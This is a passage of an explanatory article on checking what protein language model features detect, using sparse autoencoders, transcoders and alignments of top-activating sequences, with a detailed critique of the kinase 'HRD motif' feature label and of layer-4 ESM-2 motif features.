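# Checking what a protein language model feature detects by aligning its top-activating sequences with the input

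## What a feature is and how the check works

A protein language model is a neural network trained on protein sequences and used to predict a protein's structure, its function or the effect of a mutation. Researchers have found thousands of features inside these models. A feature is a learned direction in the model's internal state that is active on some proteins, or on some stretches of a protein, and near zero on the rest. Features come without labels, so to find out what one detects, a researcher usually collects the proteins that activate it most strongly, aligns them with the protein in which the feature was found, and looks for what they have in common.

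Biologists did something similar by hand long before language models existed. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* describes finding sequence patterns experimentally by identifying protein regions that share a function and then aligning them. The newer check selects regions by a network's activation, and the researcher has to guess what function they share.

### Sequences with holes in them

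A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty common kinds. Biologists write the chain as a string of letters, one per amino acid, with H for histidine, R for arginine, D for aspartate and so on. An amino acid in a chain is called a residue. The order of the residues largely determines how the chain folds, and the folded shape largely determines what the protein does.

Most of the cases below use ESM-2, a family of models from Meta with between 8 million and 15 billion parameters. ESM-2 learns by filling in blanks. The training program hides some residues of a sequence (15 per cent, according to *‘Bingo’*, a workflow that uses ESM-2 to predict essential genes), and the network must give each of the twenty amino acids a probability at every hidden place. *Endowing protein language models with structural knowledge* writes the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, as

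$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X}\,\mathbb{E}_{M} \sum_{i \in M} -\log p(x_i \mid x_{/M})$$

Here $x$ is a sequence, $M$ is the set of hidden positions, and $x_{/M}$ denotes the residues that remain visible. If a hidden residue is arginine, its position adds about 0.1 to the loss when the network gives arginine a probability of 0.9, and about 3.0 when the probability is 0.05.

This formula doesn't mention structure or function, but a network can still learn about them because evolution constrains which residues change. An enzyme tends to keep the residues that carry out its reaction, and two residues that touch in the folded protein tend to change together. A network that learns these patterns predicts residues more accurately, and *Trainable subnetworks reveal insights into structure knowledge organization in protein language models* notes that ESM-2's performance at filling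 in residues can predict the quality of the protein structures derived from it. It is doubtful that the network also learns anything like physics. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, point to evidence that these models mostly store patterns of residues that evolved together. A feature that seems to detect binding sites may therefore detect the sequences that usually surround one, and the same possibility applies to every case that follows.

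### Why not read the neurons?

At each layer, ESM-2 represents every residue as a list of numbers. The list has 320 entries in the smallest version, and Simon and Zou call each entry a neuron. Most neurons do not stand for a single thing. When Simon and Zou compared neurons with 433 kinds of annotation from a protein database, at most 46 neurons in a layer matched any kind with an F1 score above 0.5, and together the neurons matched 15 kinds. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often the annotation is present where a neuron fires with how much of the annotated material the neuron fires on. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in representing several unrelated concepts.

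A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the packing. It rewrites the list of numbers as a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero. In the version that Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, trained on ESM-2, the encoder, the decoder and the loss are

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}, \qquad L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

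Here $x$ is the model's list of numbers at one residue. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per feature and turns $x$ into one raw score per feature. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the others to zero. The scores kept in $z$ are the activations, which measure how strongly each feature responds at that residue. The decoder adds up the directions of the active features (the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$), each weighted by its feature's activation, to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. Training reduces the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$.

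Many sparse autoencoders use ReLU, which only sets negative scores to zero, instead of TopK. Suppose five features have raw scores of 0.2, 3.1, −0.4, 1.7 and 0.9. TopK with $k = 2$ keeps only 3.1 and 1.7, while ReLU keeps all four positive scores. ReLU autoencoders therefore need another way to encourage sparsity, usually an $L_1$ penalty, which adds a constant times the sum of all activations to the loss. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls this penalty the typical choice for language models and lists TopK among the alternatives. Simon and Zou used the penalty and expanded 320 neurons to 10,240 features per layer.

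Up to 2,548 of those features in a layer matched an annotation, and they covered 143 kinds. There are 32 times as many features as neurons, so the contrast with 46 neurons is a little smaller in percentage terms: in the best layer, about 25 per cent of features match an annotation, against about 14 per cent of neurons. The wider range of concepts is stronger evidence, as is a control in which Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and trained new autoencoders on the scrambled network. Those autoencoders found no features for the biological concepts, but hundreds of their features still tracked single amino acids, so a feature that fires on every glycine is little evidence of what ESM-2 has learned.

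Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) dispute the case against neurons, arguing in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons in language models are sparse and can be described concisely. By neurons they mean the hidden units inside a layer's MLP, the block that processes each position separately, rather than the entries of the state that passes between layers, so their result does not contradict Simon and Zou's count. *Weird features in protein LLMs* warns that biological language models contain unusual features that sparse autoencoders may not capture reliably. Adams and colleagues use "latent" for the autoencoder's unit and "feature" for the concept in the model. Here "feature" means the autoencoder's unit, although the autoencoder is only an approximation.

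Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder has a sparse list in the middle, but it takes the state that enters a layer's MLP and approximates the MLP's output instead of reconstructing that state. Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on ESM-2 in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*. These approximate the MLP output at layer $\ell$ using the features of that layer and all earlier ones, $\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'} + b_{\text{pre}}^{\ell}$, where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations at layer $\ell'$.

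### What proteins can have in common

The proteins at the top of a feature's ranking nearly always share some property, but they usually share several, which makes the feature harder to interpret. Biologists have separate terms for these properties.

A motif is a short pattern of conserved residues, which stay the same from protein to protein. For example, His-Arg-Asp recurs in protein kinases, the enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins. Curated lists of motifs are short, so a feature can detect a real motif that no list contains. *MotifAE* counts only about 350 motifs in the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database as of 2025.

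A domain is a larger unit that folds and evolves as a whole. The protein kinase domain runs to about 250 residues, and His-Arg-Asp takes up three of them. A feature can be specific to one domain but fire on only a tiny part of it. Simon and Zou found a feature that activates on just two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which are hundreds of residues long. It never fired in the wrong place on the 45 such proteins in their test set, but residue by residue it covered only 1.1 per cent of the annotated domain. When they changed the scoring so that one correct hit anywhere in a domain counts as finding it, the coverage rose to 100 per cent, because the feature had fired at least once in every domain.

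A family is a group of proteins that share a common origin and usually have a similar function. The beta-lactamases, bacterial enzymes that break down penicillin, are an example. A fold is the arrangement of a protein's helices and strands in space, regardless of sequence. In the Rossmann fold, which many enzymes use to bind the helper molecule NAD, strands form a flat sheet with helices packed against both faces. Two proteins can have the same fold even if an ordinary search would find no similarity between their sequences.

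Homology is descent from a common ancestor. Human haemoglobin and myoglobin, which both bind oxygen, are homologous although only about a quarter of their residues match. Homology is the main difficulty for the check because related proteins share residues by inheritance at many positions, and only some of those positions may matter to the feature. Adams and colleagues cite Gordon and colleagues (2024), who found that the probabilities a protein language model assigns to a sequence depend heavily on that sequence's relatives in the training data. We should therefore expect features that follow protein families.

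Adams and colleagues found many family-specific features, which they defined as features whose thresholded activation predicts membership in one family with an F1 above 0.7. Their example activates strongly on the central helix of beta-lactamases and only marginally on similar helices elsewhere. Family-specific features were more common in autoencoders that allowed fewer active features per residue, and in ESM-2's early to middle layers. When a feature is family-specific, a list of top proteins made up entirely of relatives correctly shows what it detects. A motif detector might produce the same list because of which proteins happen to be in the database, so the list alone isn't enough to distinguish the two kinds of feature.

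There is evidence that features carry more than family resemblance. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, used the features of a newer model, ESMC, to sort 974 enzymes into 161 classes by the reaction they carry out. BLASTp, the standard program for finding relatives by sequence, found no match in the training set for 123 of them. For those 123, a simple classifier on the features still had the right class among its first five guesses 62.1 per cent of the time, compared with 88.5 per cent for the whole test set. Much of its success on the other enzymes therefore probably depends on relatives in the training set. The 123 may also have relatives there that are too distant for BLASTp to find.

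### The database decides who can win

A ranking can only return proteins that are in the database. Three names recur.

Swiss-Prot is the part of the UniProt database that human curators have reviewed, and it holds somewhat over half a million sequences. It is useful because a top-ranking protein comes with notes on its active sites, domains and function. But its coverage is uneven. It holds many copies of well-studied proteins from closely related species, so the ten best hits may be one enzyme from ten bacteria. Nearly every column in an alignment of those ten is conserved, so conservation at the feature's peak means very little. Researchers also tend to use only part of Swiss-Prot. Simon and Zou searched 50,000 of its proteins for each feature's highest activation and set that value to 1. An activation of 0.8 on their scale therefore means 80 per cent of the highest activation in that sample,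 and a different sample would change the scale.

UniRef50 groups sequences at 50 per cent identity and keeps one representative per group. ESM-2 trained on sequences drawn evenly from about 43 million UniRef50 groups. Simon and Zou also trained their autoencoders on UniRef50 sequences, as did Adams and colleagues. A ranking over UniRef50 contains no near copies and includes proteins that nobody has studied, so many hits have no useful annotation. It can still contain related proteins, such as haemoglobin and myoglobin, which would both be kept. For their family test, Adams and colleagues clustered Swiss-Prot at 30 per cent identity, which removes more relatives but still leaves the distant ones.

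InterPro combines signatures from several family and domain databases and uses them to assign proteins to families. After ranking proteins by activation, a researcher can count how many InterPro families the top ones come from. Twenty proteins from fifteen families are stronger evidence that the feature detects a motif than twenty from one family. Restricting the database to a single InterPro family before ranking removes this evidence, because all the top proteins will then be related.

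The newest databases are much larger. Biohub (2026) released ESMC in May, and Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview* describes an accompanying atlas of 6.8 billion proteins with about 16,000 features. The larger size helps with the unstudied proteins but not with the relatives, which will be more numerous.

### The check, step by step

1. Run the query protein through the model and note where the feature fires: at which residues, how strongly, and in what shape. Adams and colleagues sort features into point (single residues), periodic (every so many residues), motif (a contiguous stretch) and domain (nearly the whole sequence). The shape already suggests what to look for.

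2. Run every database protein through the model and reduce its activations to one score. With $f_i$ for the activation at residue $i$ of a protein of length $n$, the maximum is $\max_i f_i$ and the mean is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i f_i$. A compromise averages only the top few per cent of residues. Adams and colleagues took the proteins with the largest activation, Hu and colleagues the mean; the maximum favours one sharp peak and the mean a long stretch.

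3. Rank the proteins by score and keep the best. Tsui and colleagues kept ten. This is the moment to look for duplicates.

4. Align the best proteins with the query.

5. Look for residues that the proteins share at the peak, or for a helix, a loop or a pocket that they share there. The comparison that counts is with the rest of the alignment: a conserved column at the peak is informative if its neighbours vary. The query has to show the pattern too, at the residue where the feature fires. If it activates the feature at a tenth of the level of the top proteins, it may be doing so for some other reason.

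6. State a hypothesis that could fail, and say what would count as failure. Someone who saw only the beta-lactamase feature's top proteins might write "detects a helix". That predicts strong activation on helices in other proteins, and Adams and colleagues saw only marginal activation there, so the description is wrong. "Detects the central helix of beta-lactamases" survives, for now.

The last step is the easiest to leave out. A description like "associated with binding and catalysis" fits most enzymes, so no ranking could refute it.

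### Three kinds of alignment

Step 4 hides a choice that affects what step 5 can find. In a peak-centred alignment, the researcher cuts a window of residues around each protein's most active residue and stacks the windows so that the peaks fall in one column. There are no gaps. Take two invented windows in which the feature peaks on W:

```
peak-centred      gapped

AKPWDLSGCEV       AKPWDLSGCEV
TVPWDMGCENP       TVPWDM-GCEN
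```

Both versions show the shared PWD, but only the gapped one shows the shared GCE, because the second protein has one fewer residue between the two parts. Peak-centring works well for short motifs with fixed spacing, and a sequence logo, which plots how conserved each column is, can summarise hundreds of such windows. However, peak-centring blurs anything beyond a loop of variable length.

A gapped alignment inserts gaps wherever they improve the overall match between the sequences, according to a table of which amino acids commonly replace one another and a penalty for each gap. It doesn't use the activations, so it can show whether the feature peaks in the same column of every protein. In a peak-centred alignment, the peaks share a column because the researcher put them there. However, the program for gapped alignment will align any sequences, and matches between unrelated ones may be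 noise.

A structural alignment lays one folded protein over another, using experimental or predicted coordinates rather than the sequence letters, and pairs the residues that end up close together in space. It can match proteins whose sequences have drifted too far apart for either of the other methods, and it is the natural choice when a feature seems to follow a shape. But some shapes are common, and two helices overlay well whatever the feature detects, so a good fit around the peak should be compared with the fit around another helix where the feature is inactive.

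### Correlation, sufficiency, use

When the check succeeds, every top protein has the same motif where the feature's activation peaks. This result might support three different claims, which papers do not clearly separate.

Even the modest claim that the feature correlates with the pattern needs more evidence than the top-ranked proteins provide. They show that strongly activating proteins have the pattern, but not whether proteins with the pattern activate the feature. Even if all of the top ten have the pattern, thousands of other proteins with it could have zero activation. Testing this requires searching the database for the pattern and checking the feature's activations on the matches, including low ones.

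A stronger claim is that the pattern suffices to activate the feature. To test this directly, one can write the motif into a sequence that lacks it, preferably an unrelated or random one, and see whether the feature activates. A feature can pass every correlation test and still fail this one, because in natural proteins the motif always occurs with its surroundings, and the feature may need those too. For example, a similar helix in another protein is not enough to activate the beta-lactamase feature.

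The strongest claim is that the model uses the feature to make a given prediction. An alignment cannot establish this, because it compares inputs and the claim is about the output. Researchers faced the same problem earlier with attention, the mechanism these models use to combine information from different positions. *From conservation scores to language models* reports that up to 63 per cent of high-confidence attention weights connect residues that are close in the folded protein, compared with 1.3 per cent expected by chance, but adds that this does not prove the model relies on structure when it predicts.

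Showing that the model uses a feature requires intervening on the model. Simon and Zou tested three features that fire on every third residue in collagen-like stretches, where glycine recurs at that interval. They gave the model a short sequence with one visible glycine and a hidden residue three places later, then raised the features only at the visible glycine. The probability of glycine rose at the hidden position as well. When they instead raised features that fire on glycine in general, the probability changed only at the position where they intervened. This shows that the periodic features can carry information from one residue to another, which ranking sequences by activation could not have shown.

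Even this experiment shows only what happens when someone turns a feature up. Testing whether ESM-2 needs the feature to predict a glycine in real collagen means switching the feature off (an ablation) and measuring how much the prediction weakens. It may weaken very little if other features carry the same information.

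## The kinase HRD feature, checked by eye against ten proteins

Most protein kinases share the HRD motif, three neighbouring residues (histidine, arginine and aspartate) in the part of the enzyme that carries out the reaction. Tsui and colleagues found a feature in ESM-2, L3/1918 (feature 1,918 of layer 3), that is active on these residues, and they labelled it an HRD motif detector. To choose the label, they noted which residues of one kinase activated the feature, compared them by eye with the ten Swiss-Prot proteins that activate it most strongly, and marked those residues on the kinase's structure.

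### How the feature came to notice

Tsui and colleagues presented the method, ProtoMech, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It uses cross-layer transcoders as a substitute for the smallest ESM-2 model, which has 8 million parameters and six layers. Each layer has 3,200 features, and TopK keeps the 16 largest at each residue. The transcoder has about 28 million parameters, 3.5 times as many as the ESM-2 model.

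That makes 19,200 features, too many to label by hand, so Tsui and colleagues looked for the ones that matter to a particular task. For kinases the task was to tell proteins with the protein kinase domain from other proteins. They averaged ESM-2's last MLP output over all residues of a protein and trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, on the result, with four random outsiders for every family member. They then gave each feature an attribution score,

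$$\Delta_i = \left| a_i \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i} \right|$$

where $a_i$ is the feature's activation and $y$ is the classifier's output. The score is large when a feature is active and a small change in it would move the classifier a good deal. Tsui and colleagues summed the scores over kinases they had held back from training, ranked the features, and added them 32 at a time until the classifier, fed only by those features, regained 70 per cent of its original F1. (If even the full set of features fell short of 70 per cent, they aimed for what the full set could reach.) They call the resulting set a circuit. Over all the families they tried, a circuit had 150 features on average and an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.92 for ESM-2 itself.

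The kinase circuit comes from running one protein, a serine/threonine kinase (UniProt P83104), through the model and keeping the five most active features in each layer. L3/1918 was one of them.

The search that found L3/1918 selected features that change the classifier's output on kinases. A feature that responded to kinases in general would do at least as well in that search as one that responded to the three HRD residues, so L3/1918's membership in the circuit doesn't support the narrower description.

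### The labels around it

Tsui and colleagues labelled four other features in the same drawing:

| Feature | Label |
|---|---|
| L1/1582 | arginine |
| L3/1918 | HRD motif |
| L5/1774 | ATP-binding site |
| L5/826 | glycine-rich loop, which anchors ATP |
| L6/886 | serine |

The glycine-rich loop is easy to find in the input. Residues 19 to 24 are GAGSGG, which fits the usual kinase pattern GxGxxG, where x is any residue. Marking the active residues on the structure is a useful test for the ATP site, because the residues that line a pocket can be far apart in the chain. If the active residues are scattered along the sequence but gather around one pocket, that needs an explanation. The same step adds very little for the HRD motif, because three consecutive residues are always close together in space.

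The arginine and serine labels are the weakest of the five as evidence of what ESM-2 has learned, since Simon and Zou found many single-residue features even in a network with shuffled weights. For the serine feature, Tsui and colleagues suggest that ESM-2 gathers structural context in earlier layers to pinpoint the serine required for phosphorylation. This seems doubtful, because serine/threonine kinases are named for the residues they modify, mostly in other proteins, and Tsui and colleagues also observe that last-layer features tend to follow single amino acids.

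They also drew connections between features. The weight of a connection is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the earlier feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the gradient of the later feature's raw score, before TopK, with respect to it. The arginine feature L1/1582 connects to L3/1918 in this way. This is the best evidence for the HRD label that doesn't come from the alignment, because it suggests that an arginine helps to activate the feature. But the drawing shows only five features per layer. A lysine or proline feature could feed L3/1918 just as strongly and be missing because it came sixth. ProtoMech's online viewer lists every incoming connection, so this would be cheap to look up.

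### What the motif does in a kinase

A kinase takes the last phosphate from ATP, the cell's energy carrier, and attaches it to a serine, threonine or tyrosine, usually in another protein. The HRD motif lies in the catalytic loop, which Tsui and colleagues say binds the peptide that will receive the phosphate. The aspartate has the most direct role, holding the receiving side chain in position for the transfer. In many kinases the arginine binds a phosphate on a neighbouring loop, which helps switch the enzyme on. The histidine mainly helps hold the active structure together.

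The loop has other functional residues after the aspartate. Two positions after it, most serine/threonine kinases have a lysine that contacts the phosphate during the transfer, and five positions after it is an asparagine that helps to hold a magnesium ion. These residues are conserved for the same sort of reason as the H, the R and the D. Tsui and colleagues call the HRD motif a highly conserved catalytic loop, which treats the motif and the loop as the same thing. This shorthand is harmless for a biologist, but whether the feature detects the motif or the whole loop are different hypotheses.

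### Five windows

Of the ten top-activating sequences, Tsui and colleagues print five, each as a window of eleven residues. Two of the windows occur twice, so there are only three different ones (columns 1 to 11 run from left to right):

```
window         times printed

GIIHRDLKPDN    2
RIIHRDLKPEN    2
KIIHRDIKPQN    1
```

Columns 4 to 6 contain H, R and D in every sequence, as expected from the label. The aspartate (D) is in the middle column. ProtoMech's viewer centres its windows on the most active residue, so if the printed windows are centred the same way, the feature is most active on the D.

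Eight of the eleven columns do not vary at all. Besides the HRD motif in columns 4 to 6, columns 2 and 3 are always isoleucine, columns 8 and 9 are always lysine and proline, and column 11 is always asparagine. Column 7 varies only between leucine and isoleucine, which replace each other easily, and column 10 only among aspartate, glutamate and glutamine, which are also similar. Only column 1 varies much. Someone who had never heard of the HRD motif would therefore have no reason to call the feature an HRD detector rather than an I-I-H detector or a K-P detector.

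All five proteins are kinases, so at least three descriptions fit the windows equally well. The feature may respond to H-R-D wherever it occurs. It may need the longer pattern H-R-D-x-K-P-x-N, where x is any residue. Or it may respond to the protein kinase domain as a whole but be active only at this spot. Simon and Zou's recombinase feature behaved somewhat like this third description, firing on just two positions of its domain. The residues that make a feature active need not be the ones where it is active. L3/1918 is in layer 3, so three rounds of attention could have brought information from the rest of the protein to the residue in question.

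A short window also leaves out other similarities between the sequences. In P83104 the HRD motif occupies residues 133 to 135, so a window centred on the aspartate ends at residue 140. Another well-known kinase motif, Asp-Phe-Gly, starts at residue 152. If the windows had been 40 residues long, the alignment would probably have shown that motif conserved as well, and the label would have looked much less obvious.

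The five printed windows give slight evidence against the narrow label. Tyrosine kinases also have H-R-D, but most of them continue differently. The growth-factor receptor EGFR has HRDLAARN, and the signalling kinase Src has HRDLRAAN. If L3/1918 depended only on H-R-D, such proteins should appear among its strongest, but none of the five windows has either ending. About 90 of the roughly 520 human kinases are tyrosine kinases, and if Swiss-Prot had the same proportion, five independent draws would miss them all about 39 per cent of the time. Their absence is therefore only a faint hint that the K and the P matter. The five proteins are probably not independent, which would weaken the hint further.

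### Why relatives are not independent evidence

Suppose two candidate descriptions of the feature are on the table and a new window $w_2$ arrives after an earlier one $w_1$. Under a description $H$, the probability of seeing both is

$$P(w_1, w_2 \mid H) = P(w_1 \mid H)\; P(w_2 \mid w_1, H)$$

If the second protein is a close relative of the first, their sequences are nearly the same, so their activations will be too, whichever description is right. The last factor is then close to 1 for an HRD detector, a loop detector and a kinase detector, so the second window doesn't help distinguish them.

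Two kinases share the proline in column 9, for example, because their common ancestor had it and selection kept it. They would share it whether or not the feature depended on it.

Researchers who study protein families have had this problem for decades and measure it with an effective number of sequences. One common version gives each sequence the weight

$$w_n = \frac{1}{\#\{m : \mathrm{identity}(n, m) \ge \theta\}}, \qquad N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \sum_n w_n$$

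The denominator counts the sequences whose similarity to sequence $n$ is at least the threshold $\theta$, including $n$ itself. With $\theta$ at 100 per cent, the two G windows and the two R windows each get a weight of one half and the K window gets 1, so $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is 3. At 80 per cent, a common choice, the G and R windows fall into one group because they agree in nine of eleven positions (82 per cent). The K window agrees with each of them in only eight (73 per cent) and stays separate, so $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ drops to 2. At 70 per cent, all five windows fall into one group and $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is 1.

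In fairness to Tsui and colleagues, this example exaggerates. One should measure identity over whole proteins or whole domains. The catalytic loop is among the most conserved parts of a kinase, so two proteins with the same eleven residues here could be quite different elsewhere. The two G windows may come from almost identical proteins or from kinases that diverged a billion years ago, and we can't tell which from the windows alone.

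### What the usual remedies can do

The simplest remedy is to cluster the database by sequence identity before ranking and keep one protein per cluster. Tsui and colleagues trained their family classifiers on Swiss-Prot clustered at 30 per cent identity, but took the top ten from the whole of Swiss-Prot. Ranking the clustered set would have removed near copies with almost no extra work. The top ten might still all have been kinases, but they would have differed more from one another, and columns that the feature doesn't need would have been more likely to vary.

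Sequence weighting keeps all the proteins but gives near copies less weight. This helps in columns that vary, where twenty copies of one protein would otherwise outweigh a different residue in a single distant relative. It cannot change the residue frequencies in the eight invariant columns above. If every sequence has a proline in column 9, the weighted frequency of proline is 100 per cent under any weights. Weighting would only show that there is less evidence for these columns than there appears to be.

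A stricter rule takes only the strongest protein from each InterPro family. If L3/1918 responds to H-R-D anywhere, the list should contain proteins from many families, all with the motif at the peak. If it responds to kinases, a kinase should rank first, and activation should then fall steeply, with no shared pattern among the rest. Either result would be more useful than the original ten. However, this rule discards the variation within the kinase family that is needed to tell an HRD detector from a loop detector, so it makes sense to run both rankings.

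### Proteins that would decide between the labels

A better plan than cleaning up the top ten is to choose proteins on which the descriptions disagree. Nature supplies several.

Protein kinase A, one of the best-studied kinases, has YRD (in YRDLKPEN) where most others have HRD. It is a fully working enzyme with the rest of the loop intact, so the feature's activation on it shows how much the feature depends on the histidine.

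HER3, a relative of EGFR, is a pseudokinase, a protein with the kinase fold but little or no kinase activity. Its loop sequence is HRNLAARN, while EGFR's is HRDLAARN. The two sequences differ only at the aspartate, so comparing them is close to a controlled experiment. Another pseudokinase, STRADα, has H-R-S and has also lost the K-P.

Neomycin phosphotransferase II, the bacterial enzyme that laboratories use to make cells resistant to kanamycin, is a distant relative of ordinary kinases. It has a kinase-like fold but phosphorylates antibiotics. Its loop sequence is HGDACLPN, which shares the looser pattern H-x-D-x-x-x-x-N with ordinary kinases. That pattern is a fourth candidate for what the feature detects, and the five windows fit it as well as they fit the other three.

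Finally, some proteins contain H-R-D by chance. Histidine makes up about 2.3 per cent of the residues in Swiss-Prot, and arginine and aspartate about 5.5 per cent each. If residues were independent, H-R-D would begin at about one position in 14,000. Swiss-Prot has around 200 million residues, so it should contain about 14,000 chance copies, or one for every 40 proteins. Only about 40 of those copies would also have the K and the P in the right places, so nearly all of them can be used to test whether the feature detects the short motif or the long one.

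An ideal detector of each kind would behave as follows:

| Protein | Loop | H-R-D only | H-R-D-x-K-P-x-N | H-x-D-x-x-x-x-N | Any kinase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein kinase A | YRDLKPEN | low | reduced | low | high |
| EGFR | HRDLAARN | high | reduced | high | high |
| HER3 | HRNLAARN | low | low | low | high |
| Neomycin phosphotransferase II | HGDACLPN | low | low | high | low |
| Unrelated protein | HRD by chance | high | low | low | low |

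Each of the four detectors has a different column of results. A real feature will probably be a mixture of them, for example responding strongly to the full loop in a kinase and weakly to a chance H-R-D. In that case, the sizes of the differences matter, and each row should ideally have dozens of proteins.

For the kinases and their relatives, one should measure the activation at the residue aligned with the aspartate, since a protein's highest activation may occur elsewhere. One should also compare raw scores from before TopK, which keeps only 16 of the 3,200 features at each residue. L3/1918 can have a fairly high raw score and still come out as zero because 16 other features scored higher, so a zero on HER3 after TopK would be little evidence about the effect of the aspartate.

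One can also change H-R-D in the input kinase while leaving K-P alone, then do the reverse, and compare the feature's activation. This keeps the rest of the protein fixed, which comparing natural proteins can't quite do. Tsui and colleagues made single substitutions in a different protein, GB1, and saw features switch on and off, so their software can handle such edits. For L3/1918, they report neither the edits nor any of the comparisons with natural proteins.

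### A looser "HRD detector" in another model

The closest thing to a test with distant kinases came a few months later, though it wasn't intended as one. In *Circuit Tracing in Autoregressive Protein Language Models*, Tsui, Deinzer and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to ProGen3, a model that generates proteins one residue at a time. They used the same input kinase, P83104, and traced how the model predicts the next residue after reading as far as H-R. The feature with the largest attribution was L8/897, which they labelled an HRD motif detector.

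Of the five sequences printed beside that label, three do not contain H-R-D. They have H-G-D. An overview figure in the same paper shows longer windows for a kinase feature that it leaves unnumbered. Its G's and R's come in the same order, so it is probably the same feature. With the H-G-D windows placed first, the five read:

```
GIVHGDLTTSN
GVVHGDLTTSN
GVIHGDLTTSN
GLVHRDLKPSN
NIVHRDLKPEN
```

The three windows with H-G-D come from atypical protein kinases, which are distant from the main family. They make this alignment far more useful than the one for ESM-2, because only four columns are invariant (H, D, L and N), compared with eight in the ESM-2 windows. The arginine, lysine and proline are evidently not required. If these windows belong to L8/897, its label is too narrow, and "H-x-D in kinases and their relatives" would be more accurate.

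When ProGen3 generates from left to right, its internal state at a residue depends only on that residue and the ones before it. If the database proteins went through the model in the same direction, the L and the N to the right of the aspartate cannot have influenced the activation. They are conserved because the proteins are related. The D may not have caused the activation either, since a feature that helps the model write the D has to be active before the D is there. The D column may instead reflect what the model is about to predict. So at least two of the alignment's four perfectly conserved columns, and possibly three, played no part in activating the feature.

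None of this applies directly to L3/1918, which belongs to a different model, ESM-2. ESM-2 uses context from both directions, so the K, the P and the N could contribute to that feature.

### Labels made by hand

Tsui and colleagues list their labelling as a limitation because a person must interpret each circuit using existing annotations. The labels therefore can't go beyond current biological knowledge, and some circuits may carry out functions that nobody has described yet. They call for automated annotation as the next step. They also note in a footnote that they chose the circuits on display partly because good annotations were available.

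That choice makes sense for a demonstration, but it biases the label towards HRD. Kinases are among the most thoroughly annotated proteins, and H-R-D is easily recognised in a kinase alignment, while I-I and K-P are much less well known. Nothing in the alignment sets H-R-D apart from those other residues. Automation alone would not fix this, because a program that matched the same ten kinases against the same annotations would very likely return "HRD motif" too.

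In a popular account of the work, the AMIR Lab, the Georgia Tech group behind ProtoMech, repeats the HRD label and makes a slightly stronger claim, describing pathways "dedicated exclusively to recognizing active catalytic sites in enzymes". To support "exclusively", one would have to check proteins on which a feature stays inactive, and a list of the ten most active proteins contains none.

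## Short-motif features in ESM-2 layer 4, checked with a hundred aligned windows

The kinases that activate L3/1918 most strongly are too alike to show which part of the catalytic loop it depends on. For simpler features, a larger and more varied set of windows can show which part of the sequence matters. In *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, Nainani, Reimer and colleagues guessed labels for features in layer 4 of ESM-2, then checked each label against a hundred windows from a random sample of Swiss-Prot. They call this check the Motif Conservation Test. The paper is a preprint from August 2025, and their laboratory listed no later version as of September 2026.

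The features come from an autoencoder that Adams and colleagues trained on the 650-million-parameter ESM-2. At each residue, the autoencoder turns 1,280 numbers into 4,096 features and keeps the 64 largest. Nainani and colleagues examined 44 of the 4,096 features. They had picked these because disrupting them weakened ESM-2's predictions of which residues touch in two proteins, the bacterial enzyme MetXA and yeast topoisomerase 2.

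### Labels guessed from twenty proteins

To guess what each feature detects, Nainani and colleagues used InterProt, an open-source viewer that Adams and colleagues built for these features. InterProt aligns the sequences that activate a feature most strongly and colours each protein's structure by activation. For each feature, Nainani and colleagues loaded the top 20 UniRef50 proteins, retrieved the UniProt annotations at the active residue, and noted by eye any recurring sequence pattern. The HRD label came from much the same procedure, but with 10 proteins instead of 20, drawn from a database full of near copies.

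The patterns use a compact notation. X stands for any amino acid, any other letter stands for a required one, and an underline marks the residue where the feature is active. Feature 3788 has the label XXI with the first X underlined, so it is active two residues before an isoleucine. In MetXA it is active at residue 131, a proline, and residue 133 is an isoleucine. According to the label, the feature would also be active at residue 131 if the proline were replaced by any other amino acid.

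There is some evidence for this feature beyond the alignment. Nainani and colleagues ran MetXA through ESM-2 twice with part of the sequence hidden, and in the second run they revealed two more residues, isoleucine 133 and phenylalanine 363. Feature 3788 activated at residue 131 only in the second run. Either residue could be responsible, but the phenylalanine is 232 positions away, so the isoleucine is much more likely to be the cause.

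Nainani and colleagues saw a pattern by eye for 23 features, but most of the labels are motifs only in a loose sense because they specify a single amino acid. Eight are one amino acid at the active residue itself, such as H or E. Another 14 are one amino acid at a fixed distance from the active residue, such as XXI or XXXXG. Only DXXG, an aspartate with a glycine three places later, has two fixed residues.

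As in the kinase circuit, the single-letter labels are weak evidence of what ESM-2 has learned. The labels with an offset are a little more interesting, because information about residue 133 can reach residue 131 only through attention. Adams and colleagues had already found that features in this layer can be simple. The layer 4 feature with the most weight in their helix classifier detected proline, which often sits at the ends of helices.

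### From a hundred windows to a logo

Nainani and colleagues drew 10,000 proteins at random from Swiss-Prot, excluding any longer than 1,022 residues, and recorded the activation of every feature at every residue. For each feature, they found the most active residue in each protein and kept the 100 highest of these peaks. They then aligned 21-residue windows centred on the peaks. A window is shorter if its peak is near an end of the protein, so the outer columns may hold slightly fewer than 100 letters.

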